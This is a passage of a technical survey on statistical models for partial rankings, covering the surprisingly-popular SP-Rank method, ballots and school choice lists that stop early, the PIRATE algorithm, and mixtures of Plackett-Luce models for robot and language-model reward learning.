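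### Predicting what others will answer (SP-Rank)

Merging by majority also fails when most people are wrong. It can help to know which answer people expect to be most common, and Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected such predictions in *SP-Rank*. They asked 1,152 people to order countries by population, films by box office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each question showed four items from a list of 50, or five from a list of 36. Some people gave full rankings, while others named a favourite or an unordered top two or three. In most formats, they also predicted the most common answer. The data set contains 12,384 answers.

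The method looks for answers that are more popular than people expect. Informed people often know that others will make a common mistake, while those who make it rarely expect disagreement. The score of an order X is

share who vote for X × sum over all orders Y of [share of X's voters who predict Y / share of Y's voters who predict X]

Suppose 40% of people give the correct order and 60% give one particular wrong order. Of those who give the correct order, 80% expect the wrong order to be more common, while only 10% of the others expect the correct order to be more common. The correct order scores 0.4 × (1 + 0.8/0.1) = 3.6, and the wrong one scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.1/0.8) = 0.68. The method picks the correct order even though most people gave the wrong one.

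Hosseini and colleagues combined the results for each question into a ranking of the whole list and measured its correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives results for five-item questions under Copeland's rule, which scores each item by its head-to-head wins minus its losses.

| Vote | Prediction | Votes only | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | Favourite | 0.11 | 0.25 |
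| Unordered top two | Unordered top two | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Unordered top three | Full ranking | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Full ranking | Full ranking | 0.09 | 0.81 |

When people also predicted a full ranking, votes for an unordered top three did about as well as full rankings, but votes for a single favourite reached a correlation of only 0.52. Predictions did not always help. Under the Maximin rule, which scores items by their worst head-to-head result, adding predicted favourites to votes for a favourite lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.38.

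The comparison graph helps explain the score of 0.85. Neighbouring items in each question were six places apart in the true ranking, so people compared the 1st item with the 7th and 13th but never with the 2nd. The graph therefore has six disconnected pieces. Copeland's rule can still combine them because each piece covers the whole range from top to bottom. The researchers could arrange this only because they knew the true order. Even with perfect answers, the order within each block of six neighbouring items would be left to chance, which limits the expected correlation to about 0.86.

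Scores were lower for questions with four items, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest that people provide better information when they consider more options. But each format had only ten four-item questions per subject, which could cover at most 40 of the 50 items, so at least ten items had no data. The five-item questions had 60 places for 36 items, enough to cover every item. This difference in coverage could explain much of the gap in scores.

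Hosseini and colleagues propose using the data to train reward models. The method assumes that a correct order exists and that informed people know it, so it may suit judgements of factual accuracy. When people just have different tastes, an answer that is more popular than expected isn't necessarily better.

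## School choice lists and ballots that stop early

In most of the cases so far, whoever ran the survey or website decided how many options people ranked. Voters in ranked-choice elections and families applying to schools usually decide for themselves. For 2018–19, San Francisco offered 152 kindergarten programs, and families listed ten on average. In the city's 2018 mayoral election, voters ranked an average of 2.5 of the eight candidates. Stopping early can hurt both groups. About 11% of San Francisco families get into none of the programs they list, and a ballot stops counting once all the candidates on it are out of the race.

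Analysts usually treat these lists as top-k rankings and take their length as given. Awadelkarim and Ugander (2024), in *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders*, argue that the length is also informative and model it together with the order. They use data from five elections and two years of kindergarten applications.

| San Francisco data | Lists | Options | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
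| 2018 Board of Supervisors | 33,394 | 3 | 2.04 |
| 2019 District Attorney | 193,492 | 4 | 2.32 |
| 2019 Board of Supervisors | 23,698 | 4 | 2.06 |
| 2019 Mayor | 178,924 | 7 | 2.58 |
| 2018 Mayor | 253,866 | 8 | 2.52 |
| 2017–18 kindergarten | 3,503 | 152 | 9.28 |
| 2018–19 kindergarten | 3,544 | 152 | 9.97 |

### Two ways to model the length

In the first family, which Awadelkarim and Ugander call composite models, a person has a full ranking and a list length, and cuts the ranking off at that length:

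P(list) = P(length is k) × P(these k options come first, in this order)

The simplest version assumes that length and order are independent. The first factor then doesn't depend on the utilities, so the estimated utilities are the same as with the ordinary top-k formula. The second version models length with a Poisson distribution that depends on household characteristics. The third estimates separate utilities for people with lists of different lengths. For schools, it has one set for families who list one program, another for those who list two, and so on up to 15 or more.

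The second family adds a "stop" option that competes with the others at every place. If A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 as before, and "stop" has weight 2, then

P("A, then B", then stop) = 4/12 × 3/8 × 2/5 = 0.05

Awadelkarim and Ugander call these augmented models and try three versions. In the first, "stop" has the same weight at every position in the ranking. In the second, its weight varies by position. In the third, the weights of all the options vary by position.

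Both families distinguish between replies that imply the same order. With three candidates, "A, then B" and "A, then B, then C" both put C last, but the first voter chose to stop before listing C.

Awadelkarim and Ugander fitted each model to four fifths of the data and measured the probability it gave the remaining fifth. The model with a fixed "stop" weight did worst, and the Poisson version was second worst because the real lengths do not follow a Poisson distribution. On the ballots, the model in which all the weights change from one ranking position to the next fitted best. On the school lists, it did about as well as the three remaining models.

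The best-fitting model matched people's first choices best, but it produced full-length ballots and school lists that were too long. The composite models and the model in which only the "stop" weight changes matched the real lengths well. Awadelkarim and Ugander also ran simulated school lists through San Francisco's 2023 assignment rules. The results were closest to those from the real lists when utilities could vary with position in the list or with the list's length. With the simplest composite model, too few students got one of their top choices, so a school district that wants to predict assignments should not choose a model by its simulated lengths alone.

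The better fit on the ballots does not explain why voters stop. The better-fitting model lets the candidates' utilities change from one rank to the next, which could also capture noisier choices at lower ranks. A high weight for "stop" could mean that a voter dislikes the remaining candidates or has never heard of them.

### Six meanings of an unlisted option

Suppose a family lists "A, then B" and leaves out schools C and D. The family could have at least six reasons for this, and each implies a different likelihood. The numbers again use weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

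| Why C and D are missing | Likelihood of "A, then B" |
|---|---|
| They are worse than A and B | 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.200 |
| They are unacceptable, meaning worse than having no place, which has weight 2 | 4/12 × 3/8 × 2/5 = 0.050 |
| The family does not know them | 4/7 = 0.571, times the chance of knowing only A and B |
| Listing them is not worth the effort | The probability that adding either one would gain less than it costs |
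| The family left them out for strategic reasons | The probability that no other list has a higher expected utility, given the chances of admission |
| The family cannot compare them with A and B | 4/7 = 0.571, times the chance of being unable to compare them |

These are probabilities of different events, so a higher number is not evidence for one reading over another.

The "unacceptable" reading uses the same formula as the fixed "stop" weight, with "stop" now representing the outside option of having no place.

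A family may leave even a good school off its list because listing schools takes effort. Suppose the family has a 50% chance of getting into A and an 80% chance of getting into B, independently, while C accepts everyone. The family will need C only if both A and B reject it, which has probability 0.1, so adding C raises expected utility by a tenth of the difference between C and having no place. If the effort of listing a school lowers utility by 0.05 units, the family will leave C out unless C is more than 0.5 units better than no place. Leaving C out is then evidence that C is not much better than no place, but it would not be evidence if B were certain to accept the family.

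A student who likes D best but has no chance of getting in may leave it off the list, so D's absence does not mean that the student prefers A or B.

The "unknown" and "not comparable" readings both give the fraction 4/7, because in each case the reply is evidence only about how A compares with B. But telling the family about C and D would solve only the "unknown" case. If the family still could not compare the schools, one utility per school could not describe its preferences.

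### An option that few people have noticed

Misreading an omission can produce a large error even in a simple survey. Suppose everyone names one favourite, and options A and D are equally good. Everyone knows about A, but only 10% have noticed D. Half of those 10% choose D, so D wins 5% of the time and A wins 95%. An analyst who assumes that everyone considered both options will give A 19 times the weight of D, a utility gap of ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The true gap is zero, and collecting more answers makes the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

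The analyst cannot correct the error from these answers alone. D's share of the wins is

P(D is named) = (share of people who noticed D) × w(D) / [w(A) + w(D)]

One observed share is not enough to determine both how many people noticed D and how D's weight compares with A's. D would also get a 5% share if 20% of people noticed it and it had a third of A's weight, or if 6% noticed it and it had five times A's weight.

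The simplest remedy is to ask people which options they know. Among the 10% who know both, D wins half the time, and the ordinary formula gives the correct gap of zero. Asking for longer lists is less reliable. If everyone ranks all the options they know, D appears on 10% of the lists and comes first on half of those. But the lists could look the same if everyone knew D and the 90% who dislike it left it off.

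### When the reason can be ignored

Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. To see what this means for rankings, write the probability of a reply as

P(reply) = sum over full rankings of [P(ranking) × P(reply given that ranking)]

Analysts can ignore why options are missing if the second factor is the same for every completion of the reply and zero for every other ranking. The factor then multiplies the usual sum over completions by a constant, and the usual formula gives consistent estimates.

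This condition holds if a survey asks everyone for a top two, or if people decide how many options to list by tossing a coin. It can also hold if the length of the list depends on the options already listed. Suppose families stop as soon as they have listed a school that is certain to accept them. Whether a family stops after B does not depend on how it ranks C and D, so the top-k formula still works.

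The condition fails in the example of the unnoticed option. The analyst assumes that only people who prefer A to D will name A, but 90% of those who would prefer D also name A, because they don't know about D. The condition also fails if students leave out a favourite school that they expect to reject them.

Under the "unacceptable" reading, people stop because they dislike the remaining options. If the Plackett-Luce model holds, an analyst who ignores this reason will still approach the correct weights, even though the data seem to be missing not at random, and will lose only the information about how the options compare with the outside option. For example, with a "stop" weight of 2, a quarter of the people whose ranking begins with A and B will stop there, whether C or D would have come next. The result depends on Gumbel noise, under which the score of the best remaining option is independent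 of which option it is. It also requires everyone to have the same utilities. If picky people have different tastes and stop earlier, the lower places will mostly show the tastes of everyone else.

Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, describe the usual assumption in research on school choice, which economists call weak truth-telling. Under this assumption, students rank their favourite schools honestly, they prefer every listed school to every unlisted one, and the length of their list does not depend on their preferences. Che and colleagues point out that the assumption about list length has no solid theoretical basis, although many studies rely on it.

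### Missing positions instead of missing options

Another approach is to assume that omissions depend on an option's position in the ranking but not on which option it is. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) calls this rank-dependent coarsening. Each person first forms a full ranking. A random process independent of that ranking then selects some positions, and the analyst sees the options in those positions in their ranked order. The analyst does not need to know which positions were selected. For example, if the process always selects the first k positions, the analyst sees each person's top k options in order.

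Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give the example of a process that removes an option from every ranking unless it comes last. The option then appears only in last place in the remaining data, however popular it is.

Even when omissions depend only on position, they bias the estimated utilities, just as recording only first place over second did when rankings were split into pairs. In another example, three options have weights 14, 5 and 1, and the analyst sees only which two came first and second.

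| Comparison | True share of wins | Share among observed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First option over second | 0.737 | 0.714 |
| First option over third | 0.933 | 0.760 |
| Second option over third | 0.833 | 0.559 |

The bias is large, but the better option still wins more than half of the observed comparisons in each row. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that this is always true when the full rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and the analyst sees one pair of positions from each ranking. With enough data, counting which option in each pair wins more often gives the right order. In their simulations, fitting the Bradley-Terry model usually gave the right order too, but they had no proof that it always would.

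Without the Plackett-Luce model, an analyst may not recover even the order of the options from partial rankings. Suppose 80% of people rank three options ABC, 10% rank them BCA and 10% CBA, and the analyst sees only the last two places in each ranking. A is most people's favourite, but it appears in the data only when it comes last, so it loses every observed comparison.

### The PIRATE algorithm

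In *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings*, Migali, Genalti and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to more complicated patterns, which they call positional censoring. A random process selects pairs of positions instead of single positions. For example, the analyst might see that the first option beats the second and that the third beats the fourth, but not how the two pairs compare. The process can vary from person to person but must be independent of the person's ranking.

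Migali and colleagues make two assumptions about the rankings. First, the options have a true order, and swapping two options into the wrong order always makes a ranking less likely. Second, every ranking has some chance of occurring. Both assumptions hold for the Plackett-Luce model with unequal weights and for the common Mallows model based on Kendall's tau. They show that if either assumption fails, two different true orders can produce identical data. For instance, if everyone ranks three options in the order A, B, C but reports only the winner, the data contain no evidence about whether B ranks above C.

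Their algorithm, PIRATE, finds the best k options in order. It works as follows:

1. For every two options, count how often each one ranks above the other in the answers that compare them.
2. Record "A above B" if A's share of these wins is larger than B's by more than twice a safety margin.
3. Fill in the gaps with chains. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
4. Stop when the best option has n − 1 options below it, the next has n − 2, and so on for the top k. Otherwise, collect another answer.

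The safety margin is

√[ln(3Tn/d) / N]

where T is the number of answers, n the number of options, N the number of answers that compare the two options, and d the accepted probability of a mistake. If 1,000 people rank four options, 500 of their answers compare A with B, and d is 0.05, the margin is 0.157. A must then win at least 66% of those 500 comparisons before PIRATE records that it is better.

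The number of answers needed depends on how quickly a pair can be settled, which Migali and colleagues measure by

c = (share of answers that compare the pair) × (difference between the two shares of wins)²

To rank all the options, PIRATE has to settle every pair of neighbours in the true order, so the neighbours with the smallest c determine the total. PIRATE needs on average at most

(128/c) × ln[96n/(cd)]

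answers. Migali and colleagues also prove that when c is small, every method with the same guarantee needs at least (1/(16c)) × ln[1/(4d)] answers in the worst case. Both bounds grow in proportion to 1/c, apart from logarithmic factors, which is why they describe PIRATE as near-optimal. But the constants are far apart. Suppose there are three options, and the hardest pair appears in 10% of answers and splits 60 to 40. With d at 0.05, the lower bound is about 25 answers and the upper bound is about 450,000, so neither is much help in planning a survey.

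Some noise in people's rankings can make their order of preference easier to learn. If people always rank three options ABC and the analyst sees only the top two, C never appears. If people occasionally make mistakes, C sometimes reaches the top two and the analyst can compare it with the others. Too much noise makes all the comparisons close to even, so a moderate amount is best.

### Why other methods get the order wrong

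Migali and colleagues construct cases in which established methods return the wrong order, however much data they have. One such method compares every option with a single reference option. In their example, the true order is ABC, but the analyst sees only the top two places of each ranking. B beats A in 30% of the observed comparisons between them, while C beats A in 40%, so using A as the reference puts C above B. Complete rankings would have put B above C, since B beats A in 33% of them and C beats A in 27%. PIRATE avoids the mistake because it also uses the direct comparisons between B and C, of which B wins 70%.

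Another common method ranks options by their overall share of wins. Suppose A, B, C and D have weights 100, 99, 1 and 0.01, and each answer gives only two comparisons, first place over second and third place over fourth. A is compared mostly with B and wins 51% of its comparisons, while C is compared mostly with D and wins 98%. The method therefore ranks C above A, although A has 100 times C's weight.

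The argument against a third method, Rank Centrality, is less convincing. The method ranks options by how much time an imaginary person would spend at each while moving from one to another, usually towards the better one. Migali and colleagues consider only moves out of the best option, but moves between the weaker ones can matter just as much. With the percentages from the reference-option example, Rank Centrality correctly puts B above C.

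Their simulations are stronger evidence. In one, rankings of 15 options followed the Plackett-Luce model, but the analyst saw only the order of the top three and the order of the bottom three. PIRATE found the true order, while Rank Centrality, the share of wins and a Bradley-Terry fit did not, even with millions of answers. When the analyst saw randomly chosen pairs, all four methods did about equally well. On real data, PIRATE did slightly better than the others on censored sushi rankings and about as well on film ratings.

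PIRATE recovers the order of the options but not their utilities. It uses only which option wins more of the observed comparisons, because the size of the majority depends on the censoring as well as on the utilities. The order is enough to make a shortlist, but not to predict how many people would choose each option.

It also cannot handle omissions that depend on the option itself. In the earlier example with the unnoticed option, suppose D has twice the weight of A. The 10% of people who know both options choose D two thirds of the time, so people choose D in only 6.7% of all answers. If the data record each answer as a comparison between A and D, PIRATE will put A first, and collecting more answers will make this mistake more likely.

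### School lists when students act strategically

Economists have studied what omissions mean in real school applications. Many cities assign places by deferred acceptance. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. This continues until no rejected student has another school to try. If students can freely list every school, they cannot do better than to rank them all in their true order of preference. But many cities limit list length, and students may leave out schools they expect to reject them.

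A short list is therefore weak evidence that the missing schools are worse. Che and colleagues report several surveys that compared applications with what students said they wanted:

- In Chile, 90% of university applicants listed fewer programs than the rules allowed, but only 43% said they had put their true favourite first.
- In Denmark, 20% of applicants said they would change their list if they could get in anywhere, and 60% of those had left out their favourite program. Only 2% of applicants had used all eight places.
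- In Mexico City, 20% of students whose favourite was a selective school did not list it first. Fewer than 3% of these students had used all 20 places.

Misreading these omissions can lead to bad policy. If disadvantaged students rarely apply to selective schools because they expect rejection, an analyst who assumes they dislike those schools will wrongly conclude that they don't want better access.

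*Beyond Truth-Telling* (Fack, Grenet and He, 2019) shows that how much we can infer from a single list depends on what we assume. For example, a student with a priority score of 0.5 lists A, then B, and gets into B. The lowest scores that the schools accepted were 0.8 at A, 0.4 at B, 0.9 at C and 0.2 at D.

| Assumption | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|
| Unlisted schools are worse | A over B, and B over both C and D |
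| Students end up at the best school open to them | B over D |
| Students rank the schools they list honestly | A over B |

Economists call the second assumption stability. Only B and D were open to this student, so the likelihood is the probability of choosing the assigned school over the other, which is 3/4 at weights of 3 and 1. The analyst needs only the student's score, the schools' cutoffs and the final assignment, not the list. The third assumption is the weakest, and usually gives a range instead of a single estimate. If 30% of students list A above B, 20% list B above A, and the rest leave out at least one of them, the share who prefer A to B could be from 30% to 80%.

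Fack and colleagues compared the first two assumptions in simulations with 500 students and six schools. The next table shows the estimated utility of the school with the fewest places, with standard deviations across simulations in brackets. The true utility was 1.00.

| Rules for the list | Students whose unlisted schools really were worse | Estimate if unlisted schools are assumed worse | Estimate under stability |
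|---|---|---|---|
| At most four schools | 39% | −2.08 (0.14) | 1.05 (0.58) |
| Any number, with a tiny cost for each extra school | 79% | 0.57 (0.16) | 1.05 (0.58) |

With the limit of four schools, the first assumption makes an attractive school appear to be one of the least attractive, and the small standard deviation makes this wrong estimate look precise. Assuming stability gives nearly the right value on average, but much less precisely, because it uses one choice per student instead of the whole list. The second row shows that the problem can occur without a limit on length. Listing an extra school reduced utility by only a millionth of a unit, but a fifth of students still left out schools they preferred to one on their list.

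Fack and colleagues then studied 1,590 students who applied to 11 high schools in Paris. Their tests rejected the assumption that unlisted schools were worse, but did not reject stability. Assuming stability also predicted admissions better. The tests depend on the rest of the model being correct, including the Gumbel noise, so the evidence against the assumption about unlisted schools is strong but not conclusive.

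Stability is also fairly robust to mistakes. Che and colleagues describe a study of Hungarian university applications in which 17% of applicants ranked a program without a scholarship above the same program with one. Correcting the mistake would have changed the assignment of only 4% of them.

However, stability is most plausible when students know their priority before they apply and can guess which schools will accept them. If a lottery decides who gets in, students have more reason to list every school they like, so their lists are more trustworthy. Stability also provides little information about students with low scores, because few schools are open to them. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) turns each student's assignment into a partial order and points out that the orders for low-scoring students contain the fewest comparisons.

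Sometimes the analyst does not know which schools were open to a student. Hungarian secondary schools rank only their applicants, so there is no record of whether a school would have accepted anyone else. *School choice with independent versus consolidated districts* (2020) therefore estimates the schools' priorities together with the students' preferences, and recovers both without bias in simulations.

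A more ambitious approach treats the whole list as the student's best choice given the chances of admission. This accounts for both strategy and effort, but the analyst must compare the list with every alternative, and ten schools allow 9.9 million possible lists. If the chances of admission are independent and the effort depends only on the number of schools listed, the analyst can instead build the best list by repeatedly adding the school that raises expected utility the most.

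The analyst must also know what students believe about their chances. Che and colleagues describe a study in New Haven that asked families about these beliefs and combined the answers with their applications. Many families were badly mistaken about their chances, so even the true admission probabilities would not have explained why they left a school out.

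## Robot trajectories ranked by people who want different things

Most of the methods so far assume that everyone's answers come from one set of utilities. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, drop this assumption for robots. In their example, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is so full that other fruit may fall off. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but holds toys. People can reasonably disagree about which shelf is best.

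Suppose half of people rank shelves A, B and C in the order ABC and the other half in the order CBA. If each person compares only two shelves, every pair splits 50-50, as it would if nobody cared where the banana went. If each person ranks all three, the two groups can be seen, because only two of the six possible orders appear.

Noise makes the groups harder to detect. Suppose shelves A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1 for half of the people and 1, 2 and 4 for the other half. Answers still split evenly when people compare any two shelves. When they rank all three, ABC and CBA each make up 21% of the answers, and the other four orders make up 14% each. If nobody had a preference, each order would make up 17%.

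### A mixture of Plackett-Luce models

A mixture of Plackett-Luce models assumes that people belong to M groups, each with its own utilities. If group m supplies a share α(m) of the answers, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = α(1) × P₁(ranking) + … + α(M) × P_M(ranking)

where P₁ is the Plackett-Luce probability under the first group's utilities, and so on. The likelihood is the product of these sums over all the rankings. For a partial ranking, each term is the probability of that partial ranking within the group.

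In the example, the probability of ABC is 0.5 × (4/7 × 2/3) + 0.5 × (1/7 × 2/6) = 0.214. The first group contributes most of this, so a person who answers ABC belongs to it with probability 0.89. Nobody has to label the groups in advance. But the log-likelihood is no longer concave, so a search can get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the highest.

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of a robot's states and actions. Myers and colleagues assume that each group's utility for a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features. For a simulated spacecraft, the eight features include path length and final vertical speed.

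Myers and colleagues keep 100 plausible sets of parameters rather than one best estimate. Each set contains every group's feature weights and share. They generate the sets with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a small random change to the parameters. It always accepts a change that makes the parameters more probable given the rankings, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. They run 100 separate searches of 200 steps and keep only the final set from each, because a single long search tends to stay near one peak of the probability distribution.

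These parameter sets also determine which trajectories to show next. The method looks for the set of trajectories with the highest expected information gain:

average of log [P(answer under one parameter set) / average P(answer under all parameter sets)]

The outer average is over the parameter sets and the answers each one predicts. If half the parameter sets predict one ranking with certainty and half predict another, the answer rules out half of them and the gain is log 2. If they all predict the same probabilities, the gain is zero. This choice depends on the answers so far, unlike DopeWolfe's design for people who share one set of utilities.

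With 1,000 trajectories, there are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six. The method therefore starts with a random six and tries replacing one at a time. It also selects each question without planning later ones, which Myers and colleagues note can be much worse than planning the whole sequence.

### The spacecraft and the banana

Myers and colleagues first simulated 100 pairs of experts who ranked spacecraft and robot trajectories, six at a time. After each of 15 rankings of randomly chosen trajectories, they fitted a one-group model and a two-group model. The typical error in the feature weights fell steadily for the two-group model but stayed about the same for the one-group model, because a single set of weights cannot match two people who want different things.

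For the spacecraft, choosing trajectories by information gain required about 35% fewer rankings than random choice and 60% fewer than volume removal, an older method designed to rule out as many parameter values as possible. For the robot, it required about 25% fewer than either. Volume removal tends to choose nearly identical trajectories, and comparing those reveals little.

The user study had two parts. In one, 24 people ranked spacecraft trajectories. Before each ranking, they were told to prefer either soft landings (with probability 0.6) or long flights (0.4), and the algorithm's input did not include this instruction. In the other, 26 people worked in pairs and ranked videos of a real Fetch robot putting a banana on a shelf, according to their own preferences. The algorithm's input did not identify which member of the pair had answered.

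Each person or pair gave 15 rankings for each way of choosing trajectories, and another ten to test the predictions. For the spacecraft, choosing trajectories by information gain took nine or ten rankings to match the accuracy of 15 rankings of randomly chosen trajectories. For the robot, it took about 10% fewer rankings than random choice.

The data from people give weaker evidence for using two groups. An appendix to the study compares the two-group model with a single set of weights by the average log-probability each assigns to people's test rankings. For the spacecraft, the two-group model scored −5.91 and the single set of weights scored −8.23. For the robot, the scores were −4.70 and −5.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Treating all 720 orders as equally likely would score −6.58 (in natural logarithms), so the single set of weights did worse than random guessing for the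 spacecraft. The single-set model used only the favourite from each ranking and fixed the overall size of the weights. A one-group Plackett-Luce model fitted to the whole rankings would have been a fairer comparison.

The number of groups must be chosen in advance, but choosing too many may do little harm. In a simulation with five groups, models with five and seven groups predicted best, and only the model with one group was clearly worse.

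### How much of a ranking is enough

Myers and colleagues used rankings of six because of a theorem about when a mixture is identifiable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, gives the condition for full rankings of n options, where n is at least 6. Almost any mixture of M groups is identifiable if

M ≤ ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down. Six options are enough for two groups, and eight for six groups. The simulation with five groups therefore went beyond what the theorem guarantees.

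Zhao and Xia study which partial rankings are enough to identify a mixture. They require this to hold for every mixture, not just almost every one, and count mixtures that differ only in the names of the groups as the same. The table gives their results for two groups and at least four options.

| Answers available | Enough to identify every mixture of two groups? |
|---|---|
| Pairs | No |
| Favourites from sets of two and three | No |
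| Rankings of every set of three | No |
| Top two of all options | No |
| Top two of all options, and every pair | Yes |
| Favourites from every set of two, three and four | Yes |
| Top three of all options | Yes |
| Rankings of every set of four | Yes |

More generally, suppose people rank their top a choices among all the options and also rank subsets of up to b options. Zhao and Xia prove that some mixtures of M groups are not identifiable if a + b ≤ 2M − 1, where a is 0 if there are no top-k rankings and b is 1 if there are no subset rankings. With three groups, a + b must therefore be at least 6 for every mixture to be identifiable, although that may not be enough.

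Favourites can replace a top two because of a simple identity. If B is the favourite among B, C and D, then B is either the favourite of all four options or second to A. So

P("A, then B") = P(B is the favourite of B, C and D) − P(B is the favourite of all four)

With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is 3/6 − 3/10 = 0.2, as before.

Rankings of three revealed the two groups in the banana example, but they cannot do so for every mixture. *MoPLEx* gives an example without noise, in which half the people rank four answers ABCD and half rank them BADC. If each person ranks only three of the answers, the results are the same as if the two orders were ABDC and BACD. Rankings of three show that people disagree about A and B, and about C and D, but not whether those who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

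Without noise, top-two rankings and pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these two cases either. Zhao and Xia's positive result for these kinds of data depends on answers that people rarely give. For example, if each option has ten times the weight of the next in a group's order, 4.1% of people say "A, then C" in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. Suppose B, C and D have weight 1 for everyone, and compare two populations:

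- 6/11 of people give A weight 2, and 5/11 give it weight 4.
- 1/11 of people give A weight 1, and 10/11 give it weight 3.

Every ranking of any three options is equally common in both populations. The frequencies of rankings of all four options differ slightly. For instance, A comes second in 29.4% of these rankings in one population and 29.5% in the other. It would take about 90,000 rankings for the overall difference to reach two standard errors.

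Pairs look more useful if a few exceptions are acceptable. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that pairs alone can identify almost every mixture of two groups if there are at least five options. Five is plausible because it gives ten pairs for nine unknowns, which are four utility gaps for each group and the groups' relative size. Four options give only six pairs for seven unknowns.

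The exceptions have probability zero if one draws the utilities at random, but they include a population split into two equally large groups with opposite preferences. Such a population divides 50-50 on every pair, no matter how many options there are. A population close to this case would be identifiable in theory, but identifying it would take a lot of data.

### What this means for reward models

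Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers and ignore who chose between them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses people with opposite preferences to prove that one pair per person cannot identify the distribution of utilities, even with infinitely many people. A reward model trained on these people's choices would give all the answers the same reward, although everyone cares which one they get.

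Pairwise comparisons can also hide how strongly a minority feels. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), everyone gives answer A a utility of 0.5. 90% of people slightly prefer answer B and give it a utility of 1, while the other 10% find B offensive and give it −10. B wins 56% of comparisons, so a single reward model ranks it higher, although its average utility is −0.1 and A's is 0.5. But averaging utilities across groups assumes that both groups have the same amount of noise, since noise sets the unit of utility.

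Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to pick a favourite from three answers instead of two. They cite a theorem that this identifies the whole distribution of preferences. The apparent conflict with Zhao and Xia comes from different assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features that vary enough across the answers, while Zhao and Xia let every option have its own utility. For language models, the useful features are uncertain, so a favourite of three may not be enough in practice.

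Another remedy is to record who gave each answer. In the noisy banana example, if each person compares A with B and, separately, A with C, 30% of people prefer A both times. That figure would be 25% if nobody cared. Chidambaram and colleagues' training method uses several answers per person to estimate which group each person belongs to. It trains a language model for each group, then combines these models into one that limits how much any group loses.

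MoPLEx instead lengthens short rankings. A language model writes extra answers, and the method places them below the ones people ranked. This satisfies a mathematical condition for identifiability, but nobody has judged the extra answers. Any additional information about the groups therefore comes from the assumption that everyone would rank the extra answers lower. The evidence for this assumption is that trained ranking models scored over 81% of them below the originals.

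In simulations with three or four groups, a model trained on pairs did no better than chance at sorting people into groups, but one trained on long enough rankings recovered the groups. On real data sets, MoPLEx grouped rankings more accurately than a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture trained on pairs. Tripling the length of the rankings improved performance by 4.6%.

Even a correct mixture describes how preferences differ without explaining why. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that more anonymous pairs cannot supply this explanation, because they identify only the overall direction of preference.

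### Ranked robot data in 2025 and 2026

More recent robotics research has mostly used rankings to learn a single reward function. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for robots that navigate by camera. For each moment in a recorded drive, the model learns from a ranking of 25 actions, which combine five speeds with five rates of turning.

People answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could turn left or whether it was in danger. A formula then ranked the 25 actions by their closeness to a reference action, usually the human driver's, and adjusted the ranking to fit the answers. Five yes-or-no answers have only 32 possible combinations, so the ranking contains far less information about people's preferences than if they had ranked the actions themselves.

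The method still worked well on a real robot. In ten trials in each of three settings, a policy trained with HALO's rewards reached the goal in 80%, 90% and 80% of trials. A policy trained the same way with a hand-written reward reached it in 50%, 10% and 0%. A conventional planner with a laser sensor did as well or better in the two outdoor settings (80% and 100%) but failed every trial in a hallway with glass walls. Seneviratne and colleagues did not compare training on rankings with training on pairs, and their training also rewarded the model for matching the size of the formula's scores.

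Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) did make that comparison in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, with an AI system instead of human labelers. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, which can interpret images, to rank pictures of a simulated robot arm by how far the arm had progressed on a task. They trained some reward models on whole rankings, using the Plackett-Luce formula, and others on the same rankings split into pairs. Two baselines used comparisons of only two pictures at a time. The table shows the trained robot's success rate, averaged over five training runs.

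| Labels | Calls to GPT-5.6 Luna | Open drawer (%) | Close door (%) | Press button (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rankings of three | 728 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Whole rankings of four | 728 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Whole rankings of five | 728 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of three, split | 728 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of four, split | 728 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of five, split | 728 | 89 | 47 | 7 |
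| Pairs | 728 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Pairs, analysed before labeling | 1,456 | 92 | 39 | 28 |

Whole rankings did not clearly beat pairs for the same number of calls, even though a noisy ranking of four items with equal utilities should carry nearly four times as much information as a pair. Averaged over the three tasks, whole rankings of four succeeded 58% of the time, pairs 55%, and whole rankings of three 45%. Standard errors for individual results were as large as 22 points. The number of calls also understates the effort of ranking, because each call to rank four pictures includes twice as many as a call to compare two.

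Keeping rankings whole was not clearly better than splitting them either. The largest difference was on the button-pressing task with rankings of five, where the robot succeeded 26% of the time with whole rankings and 7% with split ones. This difference was no longer significant once Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

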